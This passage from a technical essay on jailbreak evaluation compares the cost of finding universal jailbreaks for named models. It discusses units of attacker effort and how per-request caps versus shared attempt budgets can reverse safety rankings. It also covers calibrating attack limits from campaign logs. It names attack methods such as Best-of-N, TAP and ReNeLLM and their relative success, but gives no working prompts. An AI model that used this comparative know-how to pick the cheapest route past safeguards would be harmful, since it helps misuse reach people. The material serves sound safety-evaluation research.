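The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (6.3% of candidates) and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.8%), but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's candidates included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok (77%) and 231 for Gemini (46%), but again none for the other two models.

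Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of the random search in two ways:

| Model | Average spend per universal jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Above $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

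The average spend is simply the total cost divided by the number of universal jailbreaks. It can make a model look too easy to break if many of the finds are slight variations on one idea, since an attacker needs only one. The second estimate corrects for this. It is roughly

$$\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per candidate}\times\text{candidates until one works}$$

with an increase when the successful candidates share many of the same techniques.

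The choice of estimate changes which domain looks weakest, but not how the models rank. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives Grok's average cost for cyber as $24, its lowest for any domain. By the second estimate, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains in which the search broke Grok.

The second estimate also shows how much an attacker gains by moving effort towards promising candidates. It assumes that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and gives only the survivors a full test of 103 attempts, which is enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. An attacker who gave every candidate the full test would need about 5 to 11 times as many attempts.

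Errors by the automated judges probably hid some universal jailbreaks. When checked against human labels, the judges had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. If they missed successes equally often for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in cyber, where the judges missed 11% of successes.

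Judge errors are less likely to explain the clean results of the Claude and GPT models. Human reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models from the same developers, and found no successes after a second review of disputed labels.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures the search for a jailbreak in hours of expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

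The comparison covers only one pair of systems in one of the best-defended domains, and the domain can matter a lot. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. An attacker who doesn't care which kind of harm they cause would need only about 10 minutes.

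*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. This test and the earlier one, which took 7 hours, covered different kinds of harm, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards have become weaker.

The institute's universal jailbreaks also have to meet a different standard from FAR.AI's. They must work across a range of harmful requests and give answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

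### Units of effort

Each unit for measuring effort leaves out something that matters to an attacker. Attempts are easy to count, and a provider can see and limit them, but one attempt can take far more work than another.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure effort in computation instead. They estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2NL arithmetic operations to process L tokens (the pieces of text that language models work with). They then add up the operations used by the target, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge.

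They compared three attack methods on several small open models, with up to ten attempts per request. Against an early version of one model, from before its safety training, all three methods got the model to fulfill every request within ten attempts, so by the usual measure they were equally effective. But the average computation per request needed to reach a 50% success rate ranged from about 9 trillion to 59 trillion operations, depending on the method.

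Measuring effort in computation doesn't change the shape of the threat model, because every request still has its own limit of ten attempts. For one model, the computation needed to reach 50% varied about fivefold between categories of harm, which suggests that an attacker with a budget shared across requests would start with the categories that need the least.

An attack can need more computation against one model than another even when the safeguards are no better. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of a model with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the most computationally intensive attack needed 20 times as much computation against the larger one. That attack runs the target more than a hundred times at each step, and each run takes about 14 times as much computation on the larger model, so most of the increase comes from the model's size rather than from stronger resistance.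 The least intensive attack needed only 2.8 times as much computation.

Measuring effort in money has a similar problem. If a developer halves the price of using its model, FAR.AI's estimate of the cost to break it also halves, even though the safeguards are the same. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the $58 doesn't include the work of collecting the techniques and building the tools.

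Expert hours account for skill and invention, which the other units mostly miss, but they depend on who does the work. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. Expert hours can also hide heavy automation. The Star describes the institute's team using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to one system, which takes little human time.

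Choosing which attacks to run can use more tokens than running them. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, the method with all three sources of information used about 11,900 tokens per request to choose attacks for GPT-5.2 and about 2,400 to run them. The system could reuse about 90% of the text it read when choosing, which makes those tokens cheaper. The survey *SoK* (2026) counts an attack's elapsed time and its tokens, including those used by helper models.

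These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate, so an evaluator should choose the one that is scarce for the attacker in question. Someone with a single account may run out of attempts long before they run out of money, while a well-funded group may be short of experts.

### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search gives some information about how rare successful attacks are. Suppose a tester draws N candidates at random and none works. If a share q of all candidates worked, the chance of this result would be (1 − q) to the power N. Setting that chance to 5% gives

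$$q\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

After 1,000 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such candidates work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works.

FAR.AI's $14,200 figure comes from this kind of calculation. It bounds the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. The bound also can't be used to rank the models that the search didn't break. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology.

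More importantly, the bound applies only to one way of searching. If m stands for a method, the true cost of breaking a model is the cost of the cheapest one:

$$C^*=\min_m C_m$$

A successful search for an attack puts an upper limit on the effort required, at least for attackers with the same skills and tools. An unsuccessful search shows only that this method takes more effort than the tester spent. Another method may take much less.

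Ehghaghi and colleagues assign an infinite cost when a method doesn't reach a 50% success rate within ten attempts per request. One method with an infinite cost still fulfilled 42% of the requests, so a few more attempts might have been enough to reach 50%.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues explain that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models but were too expensive to run on the whole test set. The announcement therefore warns that the result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety".

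The UK AI Security Institute's results show why the warning matters. By the time the *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared, the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The chatbot they broke in about six hours in 2026 may have been GPT-5.5, which was still OpenAI's latest public model when FAR.AI tested it at the end of June. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 candidates was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

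## When the shape reverses a safety ranking

Suppose an evaluator tests two language models on the same ten harmful requests to decide which is safer. On each attempt, System A has a 5% chance of fulfilling any given request. System B has a 40% chance per attempt of fulfilling one particular request and always refuses the other nine. All attempts are independent.

| What the attacker may do | System A | System B |
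|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each request: share fulfilled (ASR@1) | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 100 attempts at each request: share fulfilled (ASR@100) | 99.4% | 10.0% |
| Ten attempts in all, spread evenly: chance of at least one success | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Ten attempts in all, weak request known: chance of at least one success | 40.1% | 99.4% |

System B is slightly safer at one attempt per request and far safer at 100. But an attacker who has ten attempts, needs only one success and knows which request is weak will almost certainly succeed against System B and probably fail against System A. If the attacker doesn't know which request is weak, the best plan against System B is to try each request once, and the two systems are almost equally safe.

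The last two rows also change the attacker's aim, from many successes to one, but the shape can reverse the ranking even if the aim stays the same. With a cap of one attempt per request, the attacker fulfils 0.5 requests on average against System A and 0.4 against System B. With a shared budget of ten attempts and knowledge of the weak request, the attacker averages 0.5 against System A and 0.99 against System B. This reversal occurs only at small budgets, because the attacker can fulfil at most one request against System B. From 20 attempts upwards, the attacker fulfils more requests on average against System A.

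### When no shared budget can reverse the ranking

For image classifiers, there is an exact condition for one system to be at least as safe as another at every size. Take two classifiers, R and S, tested on the same number of images, n. List each one's break distances from smallest to largest, as r₁ to rₙ and s₁ to sₙ. Classifier R is at least as safe as S under every per-input cap exactly when

$$r_i\ge s_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

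To prove this, we use the fact that a cap of c lets the attacker break every image whose break distance is at most c. If the condition holds and the attacker can break j of R's images, then R's j-th smallest distance is at most c. S's j-th smallest distance is therefore also at most c, so the attacker can break at least j of S's images. If the condition fails at some i, then R's i-th smallest distance is less than S's. A cap equal to R's distance lets the attacker break at least i of R's images but at most i − 1 of S's.

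For an average budget (order 1), what matters is the running sum of the smallest distances. Write Rₖ for the sum of R's k smallest distances and Sₖ for the same sum for S. Classifier R is at least as safe under every average budget exactly when

$$R_k\ge S_k\quad\text{for every } k$$

The proof uses the rule that the attacker breaks images in order of break distance, smallest first. A total budget of T breaks k images if the k smallest distances add up to at most T. If R's running sums of these distances are never lower than S's, any budget that breaks k of R's images also breaks at least k of S's. If R's running sum is lower at some k, a budget equal to that sum breaks at least k images for R and fewer than k for S. The result also holds if the attacker can break a fraction of the last image, because straight lines then join the running sums, and one joined line stays on or above the other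 exactly when its corners do.

Statisticians call the condition for caps first-order stochastic dominance and the condition for average budgets second-order stochastic dominance. The usual definition of second-order dominance looks different, because it compares average shortfalls. The shortfall of a distance below a threshold t is t minus the distance, or zero if the distance is larger than t. R dominates S if its average shortfall is no larger at any t. Two equations connect this to the running sums:

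$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(t-r_i,0)=\max_{0\le k\le n}\,(kt-R_k),\qquad R_k=\max_{t\ge 0}\Big(kt-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(t-r_i,0)\Big)$$

In the first equation, kt − Rₖ subtracts each of the k smallest distances from t and adds the results. This sum is largest when k counts every distance below t and none above it, and its largest value is the total shortfall. Higher running sums therefore mean smaller shortfalls. The first equation also implies that the bracket in the second equation never exceeds Rₖ, and that it equals Rₖ when t is the k-th smallest distance. So smaller shortfalls mean higher running sums, and the two definitions agree.

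First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because if each distance is at least as large, so is each running sum. The converse is false. Suppose R has break distances of 2 and 2, and S has 1 and 3. The running sums are 2 and 4 for R, and 1 and 4 for S, so R is at least as safe as S under every average budget. But an attacker capped at 2 per image can break both of R's images and only one of S's.

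Changing the shape can therefore reverse a ranking only if changing the size can too. If R is safer than S at one cap and no other cap reverses this, R is at least as safe as S under every average budget. So if two classifiers switch places under an average budget, they also switch places at some other cap, provided the measurements are exact.

In the earlier pair of image classifiers, Model A had a break distance of 1.1 on all ten images, while Model B had 0.5 on five and 3 on the other five. Under an average budget, Model A is safer below about 0.72 and Model B is safer above that, until the budget is large enough to break everything. Under a cap, the ranking switches at 1.1. The two shapes therefore give opposite rankings only for sizes between 0.72 and 1.1, which includes the size of 1 used in the example.

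### Reading the condition from a curve

To check the condition for caps, an evaluator needs the error rate at every cap. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed plotting these rates as a curve in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). The curve's height at a given cap is the share of images whose break distance is no larger than that cap. A classifier whose curve is never above another's is at least as safe under every cap and every average budget.

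If the curves cross, the evaluator can compare the areas under them from zero up to each threshold. That area equals the average shortfall, so if one classifier's area is no larger than the other's at any threshold, it is still at least as safe under every average budget.

Crossings seem to be common. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested five small networks on CIFAR-10, each trained in a different way. The table gives their error rates under three caps on the largest pixel change:

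| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins and adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins for two distance measures | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training was the best of the five at the smallest cap and the worst of the four robust methods at the largest. Of the ten possible pairs, four switched order between these caps. For those four pairs, the results under caps leave open which network would be safer under a shared budget. The robust-loss network had fewer errors than the network in the last row at all three caps. If that also holds at every other cap, no average budget can reverse it. (These error rates come from actual attacks, so the true rates may be higher.)

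Risse and colleagues also proved that rankings can switch any number of times. For any two separate sets of caps, they could construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier makes fewer errors at every cap in the first set and the other makes fewer at every cap in the second. Yet 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one cap.

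Reporting one cap can also influence how developers train. On two sets of small greyscale images, the curves for one training method changed slope near the cap used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, where training moves break distances just past the cap and not much further. Model A is an extreme case of this pattern.

### One classifier that moves from last to second

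The tests by Le and colleagues give the best direct evidence that shape can reverse rankings of real systems, because they kept the radius the same and changed only how the attacker could divide it. Six of their ten CIFAR-10 networks were clearly more accurate than the rest under shared budgets. The table numbers these six by accuracy under the cap, and gives the lowest accuracy that any of five attacks found:

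| Network | Unaltered images | Cap of 8/255 | Shared budget, order 2 | Shared budget, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| 2 | 93.11% | 71.72% | 39.47% | 25.74% |
| 3 | 93.25% | 70.84% | 38.32% | 24.87% |
| 4 | 92.16% | 67.84% | 35.17% | 22.12% |
| 5 | 92.44% | 67.46% | 34.73% | 21.74% |
| 6 | 93.69% | 65.84% | 40.76% | 27.69% |

The first five networks stay in the same order under all three limits. Network 6 moves from last to second, which reverses four of the 15 pairs. The four ImageNet networks keep their order between the cap and order 1, as do the four CIFAR-100 networks.

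The column for unaltered images is equivalent to a cap of zero. Network 6 has the highest accuracy there and the lowest at 8/255, so its curve crosses those of the other five, as it must if the four reversals are real. But a crossing doesn't guarantee a reversal. The curves of Networks 2 and 3 also cross, because Network 3 is more accurate on unaltered images and less accurate in every other column.

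The size of the effect is open to doubt. All the lowest figures under shared budgets come from the new search that Le and colleagues designed, which works unusually poorly on Network 6. Under the cap, its accuracy figure for Network 6 was 72.13%, 6.3 points above the lowest figure, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 points above for the other five networks. The search may therefore also have missed more of Network 6's weaknesses under shared budgets.

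But the reversal doesn't depend entirely on that search. The minimum-margin attack, an older method that did best under the cap, also puts Network 6 ahead of Networks 3, 4 and 5 at both orders. At order 1, it puts Network 6 narrowly ahead of Network 2 too, by 31.88% to 31.50%. With the other three attacks, Network 6 still ranks ahead of Networks 4 and 5 at both orders but not Networks 2 and 3, so the reversals against Networks 4 and 5 are the most convincing.

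### Why the rule fails for repeated attempts

In a test of a language model, the number of attempts until the first success replaces the break distance. In the ten-request example, System B has a lower ASR@k than System A for every k. If the rule for break distances applied here, System B would be at least as safe as System A under every shared budget, but the attacker with ten attempts does better against System B than against System A.

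The rule assumes that the attacker knows every break distance in advance, which here means knowing on which attempt each request will succeed. Such an attacker could choose the requests in System A that need the fewest attempts. With ten attempts, they would get at least one request fulfilled 99.4% of the time and at least two 82% of the time, but they could never get more than one fulfilled against System B. A real attacker may learn that a request succeeds on 5% of attempts, but not which attempts those will be.

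A lower ASR@k at every k therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model is safer under a shared budget, but a stricter condition does. Suppose each system's success probabilities per attempt are sorted from highest to lowest. If one system's probability is no higher than the other's at any position, that system is at least as safe however the attacker divides the attempts. An attacker facing the weaker system could match any result possible against the stronger one by ignoring a random share of their successes. Neither System A nor System B meets this condition, because B has the higher probability at the top of the list and A has the higher probability everywhere else.

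### What Fair-ASR reversed

The *Fair ASR* study by He and colleagues compares 11 attack methods on five language models, with up to 100 attempts per request. It uses 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 from JailbreakBench. Three methods use a fixed set of templates, one (Best-of-N) relies on random repetition, and seven use a second language model to develop their attempts. One automated judge, Llama Guard 4, scored all the responses, and testing on a request stopped after the first success.

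The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the number of attempts. TAP's early lead over Best-of-N, which it had lost by 100 attempts on one Llama model, also disappears in the average success rates over all five models on JailbreakBench:

| Attempts per request | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
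| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

To see how much these results depend on the choice of requests, He and colleagues resampled the request set 2,000 times for two of the models. The overall patterns persisted, but the uncertainty ranges of some methods overlapped at particular budgets. The ranges don't include variation between repeated runs of the attacks.

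These are reversals between attacks. They tell an evaluator which method to use at a given size, but not which model is safer.

In the same study, the choice of attack also changed which of two models looked safer. On HarmBench, Best-of-N with 100 attempts per request succeeded on 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 71.0% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so GPT-4o looked safer. TAP reversed the ranking, succeeding on 85.0% of requests to GPT-4o and 22.5% of requests to gpt-oss-120b.

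The ranking also reversed on JailbreakBench, where the rates were 57.0% and 74.0% with Best-of-N, and 87.0% and 31.0% with TAP. Replacing the model that TAP uses to develop its attempts didn't change the ranking on either benchmark.

This reversal comes from changing the attack while the budget stays fixed, so it isn't direct evidence about shape, but it does show that a ranking under one attack may be little help in judging the worst case. On HarmBench, nine of the 11 methods did better against GPT-4o than against gpt-oss-120b. But an attacker who could choose the strongest method, ReNeLLM, would succeed on 98.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 97.0% against gpt-oss-120b, so the two models are almost equally vulnerable to that attacker.

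He and colleagues found similar disagreements among three commercial models from 2025 and early 2026, tested on JailbreakBench with up to 20 attempts per request and a different judge. ReCode is their own method:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

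All four methods rank the three models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes last under Best-of-N and first under ReCode.

Although every request in the study had its own limit, the published averages give some idea of what a shared budget might change. The 200 HarmBench requests had a combined limit of 20,000 attempts, but each early success left some of them unused. Under a shared budget of the same size, the attacker could spend those attempts on the requests that were still unbroken:

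| Attack and model | Attempts used | Requests unbroken | Unused attempts per unbroken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, GPT-4o | 12,840 | 91 | 79 |
| Best-of-N, gpt-oss-120b | 12,180 | 58 | 135 |
| TAP, GPT-4o | 5,500 | 30 | 483 |
| TAP, gpt-oss-120b | 17,140 | 155 | 18 |

Under both attacks, the attacker would have more leftover attempts per unbroken request against the model that looked less safe. Sharing those attempts among the unbroken requests would therefore probably preserve both rankings, unless the remaining requests to that model are much harder to break. A small shared budget could have a different effect, as it does in the ten-request example, because the attacker would start with the requests that are easiest to break and might never reach the rest.

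### Few tests compare the two shapes

Other studies of language models also vary the size, the attack or the judge while keeping a separate limit for each request. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, randomly altering the text of requests to GPT-4.1-mini was less successful after one attempt than using ADV-LLM, a trained attack model. The random method had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

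In that study, the safety ranking of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B also depends on the attack. After 1,000 attempts per request, ADV-LLM succeeded on 75.2% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and all requests to the Llama model. Another attack model, Jailbreak-R1, succeeded on 99.97% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 98.7% of requests to the Llama model. ADV-LLM was trained on an earlier Llama model, which may explain part of the difference.

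Changing the judge alone can reverse the ranking. With the random alterations, the success rates under one judge were 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% for the Llama model. Under the other judge, they were 88.6% and 88.0%, so GPT-4.1-mini had the higher rate, but only by about one request.

Some rankings are stable across sizes. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a new defence with several others at six limits between 1,200 and 7,200 attempts per request. On Llama2-7B, the new defence had the lowest attack success rate at every limit. At 7,200 attempts, it reduced the rate from 98% to 14%, while two other defences, RT and CAT, reduced it to 58% and 22%. But the ranking also depended on the model being protected. On Gemma2-2B, two other defences had lower rates at 7,200 attempts (8% and 10%) than the new one (12%).

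Few studies test the same systems under both a per-input cap and a shared budget of the same size. For image classifiers, the main examples are the study by Le and colleagues and the 2023 study by Bai and colleagues. No such comparison appears to have been published for language models. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* presents what it calls the first systematic study of red-teaming with constrained attack budgets, but it gives each request its own limit.

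An evaluator could compare the two shapes from a single test run by estimating each request's success probability and calculating the results under each shape. The run would have to continue after a request's first success, because a test that stops there, as Fair-ASR does, records the same result for a request that always succeeds and one that happened to succeed on its first attempt.

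## Setting the size and shape from data

Evaluators usually set the size of a threat model by convention, for example at a pixel change of 8/255 or 100 attempts per request. Researchers in robust optimization often use data to choose the size of an uncertainty set, and sometimes its shape, so that a stated guarantee holds. They call this step calibration.

### A limit from 59 attack campaigns

Suppose an AI provider has a log of 59 past attack campaigns. The largest used 4,200 attempts, so the provider decides to test its next model against attackers who can make up to 4,200 attempts in total. It wants this limit to cover at least 95% of future campaigns.

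The limit falls short only if all 59 logged campaigns are below the 95th percentile of campaign effort. Each campaign has a 95% chance of being below it. If the campaigns are independent, the chance that all of them are is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each campaign:

$$0.95^{58}\approx 5.10\%,\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 4.85\%$$

So 59 is the smallest number of campaigns that gives 95% confidence in 95% coverage. More generally, for coverage of 1 − ε with confidence 1 − δ, the log needs N campaigns with

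$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The guarantee contains two probabilities, one inside the other:

$$P_{\text{log}}\Big(P_{\text{new}}\big(\text{effort}\le\text{limit}\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability concerns the next campaign, which has at most an ε chance of exceeding the limit, provided the log was not an unlucky one. The outer probability is about the log. If many providers each collected 59 campaigns and set a limit this way, at least 95% of them would get a limit that covers at least 95% of campaigns. The rest would get a limit that is too low, and they could not detect this from their logs.

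The distribution of effort can have any form, even one where a few campaigns are thousands of times larger than the rest, but logged and future campaigns must be independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers change their behaviour. If the log contains only campaigns the provider noticed, the conclusions apply only to campaigns of that kind.

With 95% coverage, the next 59 campaigns still have an even chance of including one that exceeds the limit. This is because the limit is the largest of 59 values, and the largest of all 118 is equally likely to be in either half. A provider that can't tolerate a single campaign above the limit needs a much higher coverage target, which requires far more data. With 95% confidence, 99% coverage takes 299 campaigns and 99.9% takes 2,995.

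With a longer log, the provider no longer has to use the largest value. For 95% coverage and 95% confidence, it can use the second largest once it has 93 campaigns, and the 39th largest once it has 1,000. This makes the limit less dependent on one extreme attacker and brings its coverage closer to the 95% target. The largest of 59 covers 98.3% of campaigns on average, while the 39th largest of 1,000 covers 96.1%.

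### One number for any shape

A campaign is more than a total, because the attacker also decides how to divide the attempts among requests. Hong and colleagues extend the calculation to data with many dimensions by splitting the data in two:

1. Use one part to choose a shape, for example an ellipsoid that follows the spread of the data.
2. Write the shape as a rule that turns any data point into a single number, t, where a larger t means that the shape has to grow further to reach the point.
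3. Calculate t for every point in the other part and sort the results.
4. Set the size at the value of t that gives the required coverage and confidence. With 59 points and targets of 95%, this is the largest.

Step 2 reduces each point to one number, so the amount of data required doesn't depend on the data's dimension. The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the shape either. Hong and colleagues point out that the user could pick an arbitrary shape without looking at any data. A badly chosen shape would still have the promised coverage, but it would have to be larger.

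For attack campaigns, let k be the number of attempts at each request. The two main shapes of threat model then correspond to two ways of calculating t:

$$t_{\text{cap}}=\max_i k_i,\qquad\qquad t_{\text{shared}}=\sum_i k_i$$

Suppose the 59 campaigns targeted the same 100 requests, and no campaign made more than 900 attempts at any one of them. A cap of 900 attempts per request then has the same guarantee as a shared budget of 4,200. But the cap allows an attacker 90,000 attempts in total, more than 20 times as many as any campaign in the log made. The shared budget allows an attacker to make all 4,200 attempts at one request, which no campaign in the log came close to doing.

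Calibration therefore can't show whether a per-input cap or a shared budget is better, because it can give either one the same coverage. It can only make the comparison fairer. Of two sets that cover the same share of campaigns, the one that allows fewer attacks nobody makes describes the attackers better. Hong and colleagues similarly prefer the set with the smaller volume.

### Reading several limits from the same log

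The provider might want to impose both limits, allowing at most 900 attempts per request and 4,200 in total. This excludes more of the unrealistic attacks, but 59 campaigns are no longer enough, because either limit may be slightly too low and a future campaign only has to exceed one of them to fall outside the threat model.

The scenario approach, which Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed, covers this case. It doesn't start from an uncertainty set. The user collects N cases and picks the best decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them. For convex problems with d quantities to choose, the decision will satisfy the constraint in at least a share 1 − ε of future cases, with confidence 1 − δ, if

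$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta$$

For one quantity, this is the rule that gave 59. The requirement grows with d because each limit is set by the campaign that reached it, so at most d campaigns determine the limits. The other campaigns test the limits by falling within them, and more limits require more of these test campaigns.

| Separate limits read from the log | Campaigns needed for 95% coverage with 95% confidence |
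|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 5 | 181 |
| 50 | 1,237 |
| 100 | 2,331 |

A provider that wanted a different cap for each of 100 requests would need 2,331 campaigns. If it fixed the ratios between the caps beforehand and used the log only to scale them all together, it would again need 59. The number of campaigns needed depends on how many quantities the provider reads from the log, not on the number of requests.

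The scenario approach has a drawback when data are plentiful. Bertsimas and colleagues observe that, for linear constraints, it ends up protecting against every possible case as N grows, however rare the worst ones are. Users can avoid this by discarding some of the most extreme cases. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that with a suitable rule for discarding r cases, the average chance of a violation is at most

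$$\frac{r+d}{N+1}$$

The user can rely on this bound only if they choose r, the number of large campaigns to dismiss as outliers, before looking at the log.

### When the guarantee holds only on average

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for putting reliable ranges around predictions, usually gives a guarantee with one probability instead of two. Suppose the log has 19 campaigns. If the next campaign comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. A limit at the largest logged value therefore holds for the next campaign with 95% probability.

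That is 40 fewer campaigns than before, but the guarantee is weaker because the 95% is an average over all the logs the provider might have collected. For 38% of those logs, the limit covers less than 95% of campaigns, and logs with unusually high limits raise the average to 95%.

With a log of 59 campaigns, setting the limit at the third-largest value is enough for it to hold for the next campaign 95% of the time. But that limit has a 43% chance of covering less than 95% of campaigns, compared with 4.85% for the largest value. O'Sullivan and colleagues derive both kinds of guarantee from the same sorted list, so the provider can choose between them without changing its method. A provider that sets one limit and relies on it for a year needs the guarantee with two probabilities, because it won't be drawing new logs that could average out a bad one.

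The conformal guarantee requires only that past and future campaigns are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. This is a slightly weaker requirement than independent draws from one source, which are always exchangeable.

Some researchers make the set depend on what the user knows about the situation. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2013), in *Robust Optimization Using Machine Learning for Uncertainty Sets*, give the example of an ice cream parlour ordering supplies. A set that accounts for the weather can be much smaller than one that doesn't, because the parlour needn't prepare for record summer sales in winter. One of their methods trains models to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of demand from such information and includes everything between them in the set. An AI provider could do the same with the type of account or the domain of the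 requests.

But a limit with 95% coverage overall can have much lower coverage in some situations. If 90% of campaigns come from free accounts and 10% from business accounts, a limit that covers all of the free-account campaigns and only half of the business-account campaigns still has 95% coverage overall. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*, note that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee coverage in every possible situation from a finite amount of data, unless its set includes every outcome. For a few broad groups, the provider can calibrate each one separately, with at least 59 campaigns from each.

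### Why the shape can't come from the calibration data

A set containing only the 59 logged campaigns covers the whole log but will almost never include a future campaign. The calculation behind the 59 fails here because it requires each logged campaign to have the same chance of falling outside the set as a new one, and a set drawn around the log gives the logged campaigns no chance of falling outside.

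Milder forms of the same mistake are harder to notice. Suppose the provider tries ten shapes on the same 59 campaigns and keeps the one that gives the smallest set. Each shape on its own has a 4.85% chance of covering too little. If these failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten has failed is

$$1-(1-0.0485)^{10}\approx 39\%$$

and a shape that has failed is more likely to look attractively small. In the worst case, the provider always picks a failed shape when there is one, and its confidence drops from 95% to 61%.

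Bertsimas and colleagues describe a similar problem for decisions that must satisfy several constraints. The user can divide the total allowed risk among the constraints, such as 1% for one and 4% for another. Choosing the division that gives the best result on the data creates what they call an in-sample bias, and the guarantee can then hold with much less confidence than stated.

One remedy is to choose the shape with separate data, as Hong and colleagues do, but this leaves fewer campaigns for setting the size. If the provider listed the ten shapes in advance, it can instead calibrate each one at 99.5% confidence. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most ten times 0.5%, or 5%, so the provider can choose any of them. This takes 104 campaigns instead of 59.

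Bao and colleagues study the same choice for conformal sets, where the user picks the shape that leads to the best decisions. They prove that using the calibration data to pick the shape lowers coverage by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of data points. For ten candidates, this bound is less than 5 percentage points with 1,000 data points and close to 20 percentage points with 59.

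The paper also presents a method, F-CROMS, that restores the full guarantee without splitting the data. For each value the next outcome might have, F-CROMS adds that value to the data as if it had already occurred, picks the best shape for the enlarged data, and keeps the value in the final set only if it isn't among the most extreme under that shape. The next outcome then influences the choice of shape exactly as much as each past outcome does, so it is again equally likely to have any rank among them. This takes a lot of computation, since the method repeats the selection for every possible outcome. The guarantee is still an average over data sets.

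Two papers from 2026 continue to separate choosing a set's shape from calibrating its size. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* presents a method for learning sets with flat faces, whose coverage comes from a conformal calibration step. *Which Directions Matter?* chooses the directions a set should extend in, then calibrates its radius. According to that paper, conformal methods usually certify coverage without helping the user decide which directions to keep.

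### From a hypothesis test to a set

Bertsimas and colleagues use data in a different way. They don't ask which outcomes are likely, but which distributions could plausibly have produced the data. Their method has three steps:

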